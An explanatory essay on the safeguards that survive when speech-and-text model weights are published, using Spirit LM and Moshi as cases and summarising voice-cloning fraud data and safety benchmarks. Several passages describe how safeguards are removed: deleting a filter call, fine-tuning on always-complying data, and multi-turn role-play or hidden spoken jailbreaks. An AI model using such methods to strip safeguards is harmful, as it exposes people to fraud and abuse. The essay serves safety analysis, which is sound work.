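# Publishing the weights of speech-and-text language models: which safeguards survive

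## What does a developer publish when it releases a speech-and-text model?

A speech-and-text language model takes in writing and speech and can produce either. Like the text models behind chatbots, it repeatedly predicts the next item in a sequence and adds it to the end. Some items represent pieces of words, and others represent short slices of sound.

A developer can run a speech-and-text model on its own machines and let people send requests, or it can publish the model itself. To publish it, the developer puts the weights and the inference code online. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs, and the inference code is the program that loads them and turns a prompt into output. Weights that anyone can download are called "open weights".

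Meta's research group FAIR took the second route with Spirit LM. Meta (2024) announced the model on October 18, 2024, with links to the code and the weights. As of 2026 it is old and fairly small, but FAIR documented every part of it, and those parts determine where a safeguard can go.

### From sound to tokens and back

Language models usually talk through a pipeline in which one program transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. Transcription discards the tone of voice. *SPIRIT-LM*, the paper by Nguyen, Muller and colleagues behind the release, instead describes a single model that handles both speech and text.

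Sound enters through an encoder called HuBERT, which assigns it to one of 501 categories 25 times a second. Each category number is a speech token. These phonetic tokens track which speech sound the speaker is making but hold little about pitch or mood. A choice among 501 categories takes about 9 bits, so a second of speech needs about 225 bits. For comparison, EnCodec, a general-purpose codec (a learned encoder and decoder that turns sound into tokens and back), uses 4,000 bits a second at the higher of the two bitrates the paper lists. The spoken word "stop" becomes seventeen tokens, beginning 481, 149, 40, 48.

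The language model is the middle part and by far the largest. Nguyen and colleagues started with the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a text model Meta published in 2023. They added the speech tokens to its vocabulary, gave the new entries random starting values and continued training for about two weeks on 64 graphics processors. Each batch of training data was one third text, one third speech and one third sentences that switch between the two. For example, "the cat" and "the mat" might be text, with "sat on" between them as speech.

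Training on sentences that mix speech and text improved Spirit LM's results considerably. In one test, the model must pick the fitting ending for a short spoken story, and guessing gives 50%. Spirit LM scored 82.9%, against 74.0% for a version trained without the mixed sentences. The gap was wider when the story was written and the ending spoken, at 72.7% against 57.5%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mixing helps the model apply to speech what Llama 2 had learned from text. This matters for safeguards because the same weights produce both speech and text, so a change intended for one may well affect the other.

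A component called a vocoder turns speech tokens into an audible waveform. Spirit LM's vocoder is a HiFi-GAN, which takes the tokens and a setting that selects one of four recorded voices.

In one example from the paper, someone recites "a b c d e". HuBERT converts the recording into tokens, and the code removes immediate repeats and adds a marker at the front to show that speech follows. The language model then predicts one token after another. A small add-on to the vocoder estimates how long each predicted token should last and restores the repeats, and the vocoder produces the sound. The result is the alphabet from f to v, with an extra c between r and s. If the code adds the text marker at the end of the prompt, the model continues in text instead. Given a recording of "one two three four five", it wrote "6 7 8 9 10".

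When Spirit LM handles speech, no transcript exists at any point, so anyone who wants to check the words of a spoken reply has to run a speech recogniser on the output first. A pipeline, by contrast, has a written stage in the middle, where a developer can put an ordinary text filter. Moshi, a speech-and-text model from the French laboratory Kyutai, also predicts the words of its own reply as text, just ahead of the sound (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, *Moshi*, 2024).

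The model described so far is Spirit LM Base. Meta also published Spirit LM Expressive, which adds two kinds of token to the same stream: pitch tokens from a list of 64, at 12.5 a second, and style tokens from a list of 100, at one a second. These raise the rate from 225 to 307 bits a second and carry the speaker's mood. Given a recording of "Are you really going to do that" in an angry voice, Expressive continued in writing with "he said in a voice that was almost a scream". Given the same words in a tone of disbelief, it wrote about a woman turning her head quickly. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a spoken continuation keeps the sentiment of a spoken prompt. Expressive kept it 54% of the time and Base 33%, no better than chance. Expressive was somewhat weaker at language, scoring 56.9% on a harder version of the spoken-story test, compared with 61.0% for Base.

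Nguyen and colleagues wanted Spirit LM's style tokens to carry emotion but not the speaker's identity ("biometric-free" is their word), so they trained speaker information out of them. Moshi's codec tokens, by contrast, carry the acoustic detail of a voice as well as the words, and Défossez and colleagues present the ability to generate arbitrary voices as an advantage over Spirit LM. Two models that do roughly the same job can therefore give quite different abilities to anyone who downloads them.

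### A base model, before any safety work

Meta published a base model, which is a model trained only to continue text or speech. This training does not teach a model to treat a prompt as a request or to refuse requests.

Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers produces a model that follows instructions. Safety instruction-tuning adds examples that teach the model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output. In red-teaming, the testing that accompanies it, people deliberately try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can find and fix its faults. Moshi's training had four phases, ending with instruction-tuning on synthetic conversation scripts.

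Nguyen and colleagues built Spirit LM from the base Llama 2 model, not from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had tuned for safety. They leave safety tuning and red-teaming to whoever builds an application for users, and cite the tuning of Llama 2-Chat as a reference for good practice.

People can use a base model, and misuse it, without any of this. Given ten examples of transcription in its prompt, Spirit LM Base will transcribe the next recording, with a word error rate of 21.9% on clean read speech. That is much worse than the 3.7% of Whisper, a dedicated speech recogniser, but the user doesn't have to change any weights.

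### Hosted access and downloaded weights

A developer that hosts a model sees every request. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can also limit how often someone uses the model, detect unusual activity, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut down the service entirely. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove parts of it, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and share the result, and the developer may never find out.

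*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, with gpt-oss-120b, a text model whose weights OpenAI published later that year. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

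A company that hosts a model can fix a fault for all users at once, whereas a developer that has published the weights can only release a corrected version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt the update, and that deleting the original download does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

A developer that publishes weights loses these powers over each downloaded copy, but keeps them over any service it runs itself. Because the developer cannot see how people use the copies, users gain privacy. Someone who runs a speech model at home sends no recordings of their voice to a company, and MAIAM counts local and private use among the benefits of open weights. The same privacy also protects someone who uses the model to imitate another person's voice.

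### Where a safeguard can sit

Once the developer no longer stands between the user and the model, a safeguard has to sit somewhere else. There are six candidates.

| Place | What a safeguard there could look like | Who controls it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out harmful material before training | The developer's choice stands, but anyone with a copy can train it on more data |
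| Weights | Refusals that the model learned in safety instruction-tuning | Whoever holds a copy |
| Inference code | A filter on prompts or output; a step that adds a watermark, a hidden signal that a detector can find; a fixed menu of voices | Whoever runs the code |
| A component held back | The developer keeps the part that turns a recording of a person into a description of their voice | The developer, until the part leaks or someone builds a substitute |
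| Licence | Terms that forbid certain uses | The developer, who has to find the offender and act |
| Hosting site | Registration before download; removal of a page | The site, for the copies on its own servers |

The places differ most in how much work it takes to remove a safeguard. A filter in the inference code is a separate step in a program that the user runs, so the user can delete the line that calls it. *Open Technical Problems* describes tools of this kind as valuable to ship with a model and trivial for its users to disable. To remove a refusal that is in the weights, someone has to train it away or change them in some other way, and the effort this takes has to be measured by experiment.

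Filtering the training data looks like a stronger safeguard, because an attacker can't uncover what a model never learned. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions evidence that filtering out harmful topics prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it calls the technical methods for such models immature overall. It is also unclear how well filtering would work for speech, since a developer can drop a topic from the data, but sounding convincingly human is the purpose of a speech model. Spirit LM's developers did exclude one kind of material, computer code, from its text data, because code has little to do with speech.

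Holding back a component is the only one of the six that keeps something under the developer's physical control. It works as long as outsiders cannot make the missing component themselves. A licence limits what people may do with the model but removes none of its abilities. For example, Meta released Spirit LM under a licence for non-commercial research, but the files run equally well on a company's computer.

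### Three levels of survival

A safeguard survives publication if it keeps working, which depends on what each person does to their copy of the model.

In the mildest case, someone downloads the release and runs it as supplied. Almost any safeguard survives this, even one in the inference code. For example, a person who runs Spirit LM with Meta's unmodified program will get one of the four voices. This case matters because many users never change anything.

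Ordinary modification is a harder test, because a safeguard may disappear even when the person altering the model has nothing against it. Suppose the original code adds a watermark after the vocoder, and a user moves the model to a faster program that lacks this step. The new program's output has no watermark, and the user may not know that there ever was one. Further training can do similar damage inside the weights. When Nguyen and colleagues turned Llama 2 into Spirit LM Base, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46.2% to 36.9%. This unintended drop shows that new training can weaken what a model learned earlier, but it does not predict what would happen to refusals, which are a different kind of learned behaviour from knowledge.

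At the third level, deliberate removal, someone sets out to remove the safeguard, for example by deleting the call to a filter or by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with every request. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in the weights withstands such fine-tuning. These attacks are common for text models. *Open Technical Problems* mentions thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

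The second and third levels can involve the same technique. The Hugging Face user adamo1139 posted *Meta_Spirit-LM-AEZAKMI-a1*, a version of Spirit LM whose retrained language model fits in one 13.5-gigabyte file. Meta had supplied inference code but no training code, which evidently did not prevent the retraining. adamo1139 calls the result "somewhat capable" of answering written instructions in speech. This was an ordinary modification because Spirit LM's weights held no refusals to remove. But the dataset, AEZAKMI V2, was meant for chatbots that do not refuse, so the same run on a safety-tuned model would have been an attempt at deliberate removal.

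Deliberate removal of a safeguard also takes only one person, who can then post the altered model for others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a single modification can give a large number of users access to a compromised model. Those users don't need to know how to retrain a model, because they can run the altered copy as supplied.

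## What harm can a speaking model do that a text model cannot?

A speech-and-text model can do most of the harm a text model can, because it can also write. Nguyen and colleagues list fake news, spam and biased or toxic output among the risks that Spirit LM shares with earlier language models. Speech adds to these risks because people recognise each other by voice and react to tone. A recording also holds information about the speaker that a transcript leaves out.

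A speaking model can do harm in five ways that a text model cannot: impersonating a real person, reproducing voices from the training data, conveying abuse through tone, performing worse for some accents, and drawing conclusions about a person from their voice. Impersonation is by far the best documented.

### Impersonating a real person

Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. If a model's speech tokens carry the acoustic detail of a voice, the user can supply a few seconds of someone talking, and the model continues in the same voice. Nguyen and colleagues name this as a risk of speech models. Other systems use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a person's voice sounds. One component computes the embedding from the recording, and another generates speech to match it.

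A speaking model can impersonate someone by imitating their voice. A text model can imitate a person's writing style, but few people would send money because an email sounded like their son. They are more likely to trust a call in his voice, and some banks accept a customer's voice as proof of identity over the phone.

### How often do clones fool listeners?

A clone has to sound like the right person, and it has to sound human. Researchers have tested both.

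*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested how closely cloned voices resemble the real ones by playing pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asking whether both had the same speaker. The voices belonged to 100 public figures in the United States, and the clips averaged about 12 seconds. The clones were made with Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system.

| What listeners heard after a real recording of a speaker | Share of answers that it was the same person |
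|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 26% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% |

Listeners rejected the clone 41% of the time, only ten percentage points more often than they rejected a genuine second recording of the speaker (31%). The clones varied in quality, and for 26% of the 400 clone pairs, most listeners said the speakers were different people.

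Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found a higher figure in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, where participants judged a clone and its real counterpart to be the same person about 80% of the time. The two studies used different recordings, so the gap between 59% and 80% doesn't show that one cloning system is better than the other.

Barrington and colleagues also found that participants correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some with human voices and some with AI voices. On average they did worse than chance, often mistaking each kind of voice for the other. Many relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional expression, which current systems can reproduce. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026)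 likewise concludes that people can't reliably detect synthetic speech unaided.

These experiments may exaggerate the danger to families, because most listeners didn't know the voices well. In *VIPBench*, 78% of the judgments came from trials in which the listener failed to pick the first speaker's name from a short list. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also used unfamiliar voices, and cautions that a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to a partner or close friend. On the other hand, people in an experiment know they are judging voices, so they may be more alert to a fake than a parent who answers a call from what sounds like their crying child.

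The studies also provide little evidence about downloadable models. Tang and Groh made their main set of clones with a commercial system, as did Barrington and colleagues. The results show that cloning works well enough to deceive people, but a downloadable model could be better or worse at it.

### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 that made some reference to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI had not published such figures before, so they can't be compared with earlier years.

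The $893 million covers more than voice cloning. The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence, including chatbots that write messages and generated videos of celebrities. Investment scams account for $632 million of the total, or 71%.

Only one of the FBI's figures is mainly about cloned voices. Victims reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-related email fraud, in which criminals pose as executives or business partners. The FBI says these criminals may request payment using cloned voices or AI-written emails, but it doesn't report separate losses for each. Employment scams involving AI cost almost $13 million. The FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, apparently more to get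 into company networks than to take money directly.

Losses from voice cloning could well be higher than these figures suggest, because many victims never file a complaint, and someone who believes they spoke to their grandson's lawyer may not know that AI was involved. The FBI argues that many investment victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, citing the gap between the $632 million counted as AI-related and total investment losses of more than $8 billion. But the gap would look the same if most of those scams used no AI. The figures could also be too high, because a complaint that refers to AI doesn't prove that the criminal used it.

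None of the figures separate hosted services from downloaded models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

### Two cases

In June 2025 someone used the messaging app Signal to pose as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. A State Department cable, which the press reported in July, described AI-generated voice and text messages to three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. Public accounts of the cable don't identify the culprit or the tool, which could have been a hosted service or a model on the culprit's own computer. There were other such attempts, and the FBI warned the public in both May and December 2025 about people posing as senior US officials in messages.

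In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The recording was made with a voice-cloning tool hosted by the company ElevenLabs. Hosting the tool did not prevent the misuse, but because of it the company was able to suspend the account behind the recording.

Both cases show that people use cloned voices to deceive, but neither provides evidence that open weights made the deception possible. The cases also don't establish that open weights play little part in such deception. A hosted service keeps records that can lead investigators to it, while a downloaded model leaves none with its developer, so hosted tools may be over-represented among cases where the tool is known.

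### Voices from the training data

Language models memorise some of their training data, particularly material that appears repeatedly. A text model can repeat a private passage, and a speech model may also reproduce the voice of the person who spoke it, even though the user never supplied a recording and may not know whose voice it is.

A model's tokens and vocoder determine whether it can repeat a memorised recording in the original speaker's voice. Moshi could do this. Spirit LM would speak the same words in one of its four voices, which would hide who the speaker was but could still reveal what they said.

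Nguyen and colleagues trained Spirit LM on about 570,000 hours of speech. Training went through the 111,000 hours that came with matching text nearly four times, but covered only about a tenth of the text collection. The model therefore had more opportunity to memorise those recordings than most of the text, though this doesn't establish that it memorised any recordings.

### Abuse in the tone of voice

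A speaking model can use its tone of voice to insult or frighten someone with words that would pass any text filter. "Well done", for example, can be praise or mockery, but the transcript is the same. The usual way to check speech is to transcribe it and look for offensive language, which misses this harm because the transcript leaves out the tone.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Spirit LM with prompts meant to provoke toxic words and left toxic sarcasm and other non-verbal abuse to future work. The omission matters for Spirit LM Expressive because its extra tokens control pitch and style. A developer could use safety instruction-tuning to stop it from writing threats and still not know whether it would say something harmless in a threatening voice.

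### Accents

A speech model learns accents from its training data, so it will probably do worse at understanding and producing those that are rare there. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model may continue a speaker's words in a different accent or dialect, possibly only for speakers from under-represented groups. A text model can also handle a dialect badly, but it can't reply to a speaker in a different accent.

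The evidence on whether voice cloning works worse for some accents is mixed, partly because "worse" can mean several things. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) compared recordings of people with different accents to clones of their voices from two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Speechify. Crowdworkers rated how natural each voice sounded without knowing which were clones. The share who preferred the clone did not differ significantly between accents for either service. But a clone can sound natural and still lose the speaker's accent, which naturalness ratings from strangers would not reveal.

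Publishing the weights could reduce this harm. A community whose accent the developer overlooked can collect its own recordings and fine-tune the model, without waiting for the developer to fund the work. Nguyen and colleagues also see a possible benefit for languages that people speak but rarely write, although they evaluated Spirit LM only in English.

### What a voice reveals about the speaker

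People can often guess a stranger's age, sex, region and mood from a short phone call. A model that takes in speech directly may pick up the same cues, which a transcript would mostly remove. A company could use such a model to sort callers by apparent age or origin without telling them, which would put the people talking to the model at risk.

How well this works again depends on the tokens, and Moshi's keep more information to infer from than Spirit LM's. Spirit LM isn't good at putting a speaker's mood into words. When its Expressive version continued emotional speech in writing, the sentiment of the text matched that of the speech 36% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

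Recognising who is speaking is the most obvious privacy violation, and it doesn't require a language model. Tang and Groh tested eleven publicly available speech models, and the four best at telling speakers apart had equal error rates below 2%. The equal error rate is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Someone who wants to identify callers can already download a small specialised program, so for this purpose a speech-and-text model adds convenience more than a new ability.

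### What a model with one fixed voice can still do

Restricting a model to one voice is an obvious response to voice cloning. If the restriction holds, it prevents some of these harms but not others.

| Harm | Does it need voice cloning? | What remains with one fixed voice |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a particular person | Yes | Only the person whose voice it is, or someone who sounds similar |
| Posing as a bank employee or official whom the victim has never met | No | All of it |
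| Reproducing training recordings | No, but the model must be able to produce many voices to reproduce the speaker's | The words, without the original voice |
| Abuse through tone | No | All of it, if the voice can express emotion |
| Worse results for some accents | No | Misunderstood speech, and replies in a single accent |
| Inferring traits from a voice | No | All of it, because it depends on the speech going in |

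The second row matters a great deal for fraud. A caller who claims to be from the tax office only has to sound like a person who might work there. Listeners to the simulated calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?* couldn't reliably tell artificial voices from human ones, which suggests that an artificial voice is good enough for this. Limiting a model to a fixed voice would prevent scams that imitate a relative in distress, but not calls from fake officials. For those calls, a model mostly adds the ability to make many at once without hiring callers.

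A fixed voice may also belong to a real person. Spirit LM's four voices come from people who recorded speech for a dataset called Expresso, and anyone who downloads the model can make those voices say anything.

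## What did developers test before release, and what did they find?

The papers that introduced Spirit LM and Moshi in 2024 both report safety tests. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often Spirit LM responds to a harmless prompt with offensive language. Défossez and colleagues tested how Moshi answers harmful requests, whether it repeats training recordings, and whether it keeps to its own voice. Outside researchers have since tested newer open models on problems that neither paper covered.

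### Offensive language

Nguyen and colleagues measured added toxicity, which is an increase in toxicity from the prompt to the output. They adapted the idea from Seamless, Meta's family of speech translation models. A simple count of offensive outputs would partly reflect the prompts, because a model will often continue an offensive prompt with more offensive content.

The prompts came from HolisticBias, a set of sentences that mention people's characteristics, such as nationality, disability or sexual orientation. Earlier work had found that these sentences tend to provoke toxic output. Spirit LM continued the written sentences with text and synthetic readings of them with speech.

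Two tools measured added toxicity. ETOX counts words that are on a list of toxic terms, and a continuation has added toxicity if it contains more of them than the prompt. For speech, ETOX searches a transcript produced by a speech recogniser. MuTox is a trained classifier that scores each sentence or recording, and a continuation has added toxicity if its score is more than 0.7 above the prompt's. Unlike a word list, a classifier can catch an insult made of ordinary words.

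For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran the same prompts through a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the speech, Llama 2 wrote the continuation and a separate program read it aloud.

| Prompt and output | Measure | Spirit LM Base: added toxicity | Pipeline: added toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ETOX | 1.19% | 1.22% |
| Text | MuTox | 2.69% | 2.63% |
| Speech | ETOX on a transcript | 1.06% | 1.17% |
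| Speech | MuTox | 3.75% | 2.70% |

The two systems are about equal except on the MuTox measure for speech, where Spirit LM's rate is higher by about one continuation in 95. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their speech training data may contain more toxic material, and they leave mitigation to future work. Their explanation is plausible, since Spirit LM did no worse than the pipeline in text. But the two systems also use different synthetic voices, and MuTox scores may depend on the sound as well as the words.

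Prompts about gender and sexual orientation produced the most added toxicity in both speech and text. The published rates cover Spirit LM Base but not Spirit LM Expressive.

Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi on ALERT, a benchmark of prompts about hate, self-harm, weapons, crime, sex and drugs. A score of 100 means that every answer was safe. Moshi scored 83.05, so about one answer in six was unsafe. The paper also gives scores for ten text models, including Llama 2 at 99.98, GPT-4 at 99.18, Mistral at 75.45 and Alpaca at 62.13. The Llama 2 score presumably belongs to the safety-tuned chat version, whereas Meta built Spirit LM on the base model, so the score isn't evidence of Spirit LM's safety.

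Moshi averaged 83.05, but its scores varied widely by topic: 98.12 on biological weapons, 73.68 on cybercrime and 62.95 on cannabis. Défossez and colleagues place Moshi in the middle of the ranking, although it comes eighth of eleven. They attribute the top scores to the private annotation and red-teaming that large companies can afford. In their conclusion, they credit Moshi with "not generating toxic content", which is hard to reconcile with its average score.

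Défossez and colleagues used ALERT to score only the text that Moshi produces along with its speech. They did this to make comparison with text models easier, and they acknowledge that irony and tone also carry meaning. So neither paper measured whether a model can be abusive through its tone of voice.

### Repeating training recordings

Défossez and colleagues also tested how often Moshi reproduces memorised training audio, which they call regurgitation. The reproduced audio can include background music as well as the words and the voice.

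Moshi's developers searched its training data for repeated audio and picked the most frequent clip long enough to recognise reliably, which lasted 16 seconds. They had versions of the model generate speech up to 100,000 times each, then counted exact copies of the clip and checked the matches by hand.

The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Without a prompt, the model never produced the clip at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely token. At the temperatures people normally use, it produced the clip in 0.13% to 0.19% of unprompted attempts.

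When prompted with the first three seconds of the clip, the model completed it 98.4% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and every time at a temperature of zero. Someone who already has the start of a frequently repeated recording could therefore almost always get the model to produce the rest.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduced the rate to zero, even with the three-second prompt. To find the duplicates, Défossez and colleagues computed a fingerprint for each piece of audio from its strongest frequencies and their timing, much as a song-recognition app does. During training, they filtered out segments that matched at least ten or so others.

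The version fine-tuned for conversation didn't reproduce the clip in 1,000 attempts either, but that is a small sample for something so rare. At a rate of 0.19%, a model would average about two copies in 1,000 attempts, and about one time in seven it would produce none.

Défossez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning "could potentially be over-ridden" and may not be enough to prevent regurgitation. Removing duplicates is a form of data filtering, so it is probably the better safeguard for a published model.

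Both results concern a single clip, the one the model was most likely to have memorised. The filter doesn't remove recordings that occur only a few times, and the test doesn't measure how often the model repeats them.

### Keeping to the intended voice

Moshi's codec can represent any voice, so the model could start to imitate the person it is talking to. To measure how often this happens, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used a speaker-recognition model to compute an embedding for each stretch of Moshi's speech, then compared it with the embeddings of each speaker's opening stretch.

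Moshi's speech was closer to its own opening in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133. It also didn't drift over time, as the share closer to its own opening was 98.4% for speech that began 20 to 25 seconds into the conversation and 99.3% at 40 to 45 seconds. Défossez and colleagues conclude that using a consistent voice for Moshi in instruction-tuning was enough to make it robust.

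This is good evidence that Moshi rarely imitates people by accident. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate imitation, because the test simulated ordinary conversations, not attempts to make Moshi change its voice. The measure is also lenient, since speech that resembled neither speaker would still count as a success if it was slightly closer to Moshi's opening speech than to the other speaker's voice.

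### Harmful requests spoken aloud

ALERT's prompts are written, but people mostly talk to a speech model. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested several voice assistants on 520 harmful instructions read aloud by a synthetic voice. Moshi refused 44.23% of them.

That score measures something different from the 83.05 on ALERT, although it looks far worse. Chen and colleagues counted a refusal only when the answer contained a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". An answer that was harmless because it was confused therefore counted as a failure to refuse, and Moshi's answers were often confused. Its answers to ordinary spoken questions averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

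The same experiment compared written and spoken versions of each request. VITA, another open model, refused 95.19% of the written requests but only 26.73% of the spoken ones. Qwen2-Audio refused 96.73% of both, so accepting speech doesn't have to make a model refuse less often.

*AHELM* (2025) tested models with spoken jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The open models Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio refused 51.1% and 46.7% of them. Two versions of OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also hosted, refused only 53.3%. The jailbreaks came from an earlier paper, where they worked against GPT-4o, and *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may since have fixed the weakness.

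By 2026, open models were refusing most plainly harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, MiMo-Audio and Kimi-Audio in English and Chinese. Each model refused more than 91% of explicitly harmful requests made without a jailbreak, and putting the requests into speech made little difference. *VoiceBench* used different requests and a different counting method, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much of the change is real progress.

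Whether spoken prompts lead to more toxic answers also varies by model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 gave somewhat more toxic answers to spoken prompts, while Qwen2 gave somewhat more toxic answers to written ones.

### Harmless words in a risky situation

Some requests are risky only because of who makes them. An adult who asks how to drill holes in a wall should get instructions, but a young child whose request has an identical transcript should be told that they need an adult's help.

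Wang and colleagues built part of their benchmark from such cases. They kept the words fixed and changed the speaker's voice or the background sounds. They also reminded the models beforehand that the speaker, the delivery and the surroundings might matter. They counted an answer as aware of the risk if it mentioned the relevant cue and then either gave a warning or declined. In a separate test on the same recordings, they asked each model directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult.

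| Open model | Identified a child's voice when asked | Took the child's voice into account when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| MiMo-Audio | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| MiMo-Audio, reasoning version | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 92.0% | 18.5% |

Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio mostly failed to recognize that the speaker was a child. Qwen3-Omni usually recognized this when asked, but it answered 98.2% of the children's requests as if an adult had made them. When Wang and colleagues stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the score of Qwen3-Omni's reasoning version rose from 18.5% to 58.0%. Much of its problem was therefore that it didn't act on information it had already extracted from the sound.

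The scoring is strict because a safe answer that doesn't mention the child earns no credit. Only a third of Kimi-Audio's answers to children were straightforward instructions, and most of the rest were off-topic, broken or too general to count. Most of the recordings are synthetic. Wang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with human speakers, but not the tests with children's voices. The average scores for the safety and privacy cues they retested changed by at most 3.2 percentage points.

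They also tested whether models would guess sensitive facts about a person, such as their income, from a voice recording alone. Qwen3-Omni declined 0.26% of the time and MiMo-Audio 0.13%. A user can therefore cause the privacy harm described earlier by simply asking these models, without modifying or tricking them.

These tests measure how models respond to the user's voice. They don't measure abuse in the model's own voice.

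### Other languages

Nguyen and colleagues evaluated Spirit LM only in English, and the 2026 results suggest that good behaviour in one language may not carry over to another. In one fairness test, Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between two candidates who differed only in a demographic label, and the fair response was to express no preference. Kimi-Audio expressed no preference in 37.2% of the spoken English cases about competence and in 0.4% of the Chinese ones.

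Wang and colleagues doubt that poor comprehension is the main reason for such gaps, since some models, including Kimi-Audio, recognised private information in Chinese but still disclosed it. The researchers suspect that developers use mostly English data for safety training, but can't confirm this because the companies don't publish what the data contain.

### People trying to break the model

HolisticBias and ALERT are fixed lists of prompts. Red-teaming is meant to simulate a person who wants harmful output and can change approach after each failure.

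The year before it released Spirit LM, Meta had testers try to cause serious errors in its speech translation model SeamlessExpressive. *Seamless* (2023) reports 1,168 records of these attempts. Toxicity was the most common kind of error, occurring in 4.2% of all attempts and 27.5% of the successful ones, which implies that about 15% of attempts succeeded. In 56% of the toxicity cases, the model added something offensive. In another 28%, it removed an insult that belonged in the translation.

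The instructions for testers of a related model, SeamlessM4T v2, suggested speaking very fast or slowly and pausing unnaturally. *Towards Red Teaming in Multimodal and Multilingual Translation* (2024) describes 438 usable attempts, in which the model removed insults more often than it added them (48% of toxicity cases against about 25%). An automatic test for added toxicity would miss the removals. Removals matter less for Spirit LM, which continues a prompt and has no original to reproduce faithfully.

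Meta had a method for red-teaming speech models, but the Spirit LM paper reports only an automatic toxicity test. Leaving red-teaming to application builders is easier to defend for a base model, because it has no refusals for a tester to get around. However, those builders may have far less money and experience than Meta.

Determined users can greatly change the results. When Wang and colleagues spread a jailbreak over several turns of conversation, using role play and misleading logic, most of the models they tested refused fewer than 15% of written requests. Refusals held up somewhat better when the requests were spoken. Another attack hid a spoken harmful instruction behind a harmless request. Kimi-Audio gave unsafe answers in only 5.1% of the English cases, but it had handled all of those instructions safely when they were given alone.

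All of these attacks work on an unmodified model.

### One version of the model

A safety test evaluates one checkpoint, the set of weights saved at a particular point in training, with particular inference code and settings. Anyone who downloads the model can change the weights, code and settings.

The result of Défossez and colleagues' regurgitation test depended on the temperature setting, which can be changed without any training. If they had tested only at a temperature of zero, they would have concluded that the model doesn't repeat the clip unprompted.

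Défossez and colleagues also tested compression by reducing the number of bits used to store each of Moshi's weights. The sound stayed close to the original down to 4 bits, but scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, dropped significantly with fewer than 6 bits. A listener could therefore mistake a compressed copy for the original even though its answers are worse. The paper gives only one ALERT score for Moshi, so it doesn't show whether compression also changes the model's answers to harmful requests.

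Further training can have a much larger effect. LLaMA-Omni's developers built it from a version of Llama 3.1 that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues combined the same text model with a speech recogniser, the pipeline refused 98.08% of their harmful spoken instructions. LLaMA-Omni refused only 11.35% of them, although it refused 98.46% of the written ones. It answered ordinary spoken questions reasonably well, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An accurate safety score for the original Llama model would therefore have been a poor guide to how LLaMA-Omni responds to speech.

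Evidence of a dangerous ability carries over to modified copies more reliably than evidence of safe behaviour. If a model can complete a memorised recording, everyone who downloads it gets that ability, and people who want to use it have no reason to remove it. Test results showing that a model refuses harmful requests hold for unmodified copies, but further training may make it stop refusing. To find out how easily, the developer has to retrain the model before release, as an attacker would, and test it again.

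## Can a developer enforce conditions on published weights, or take them back?

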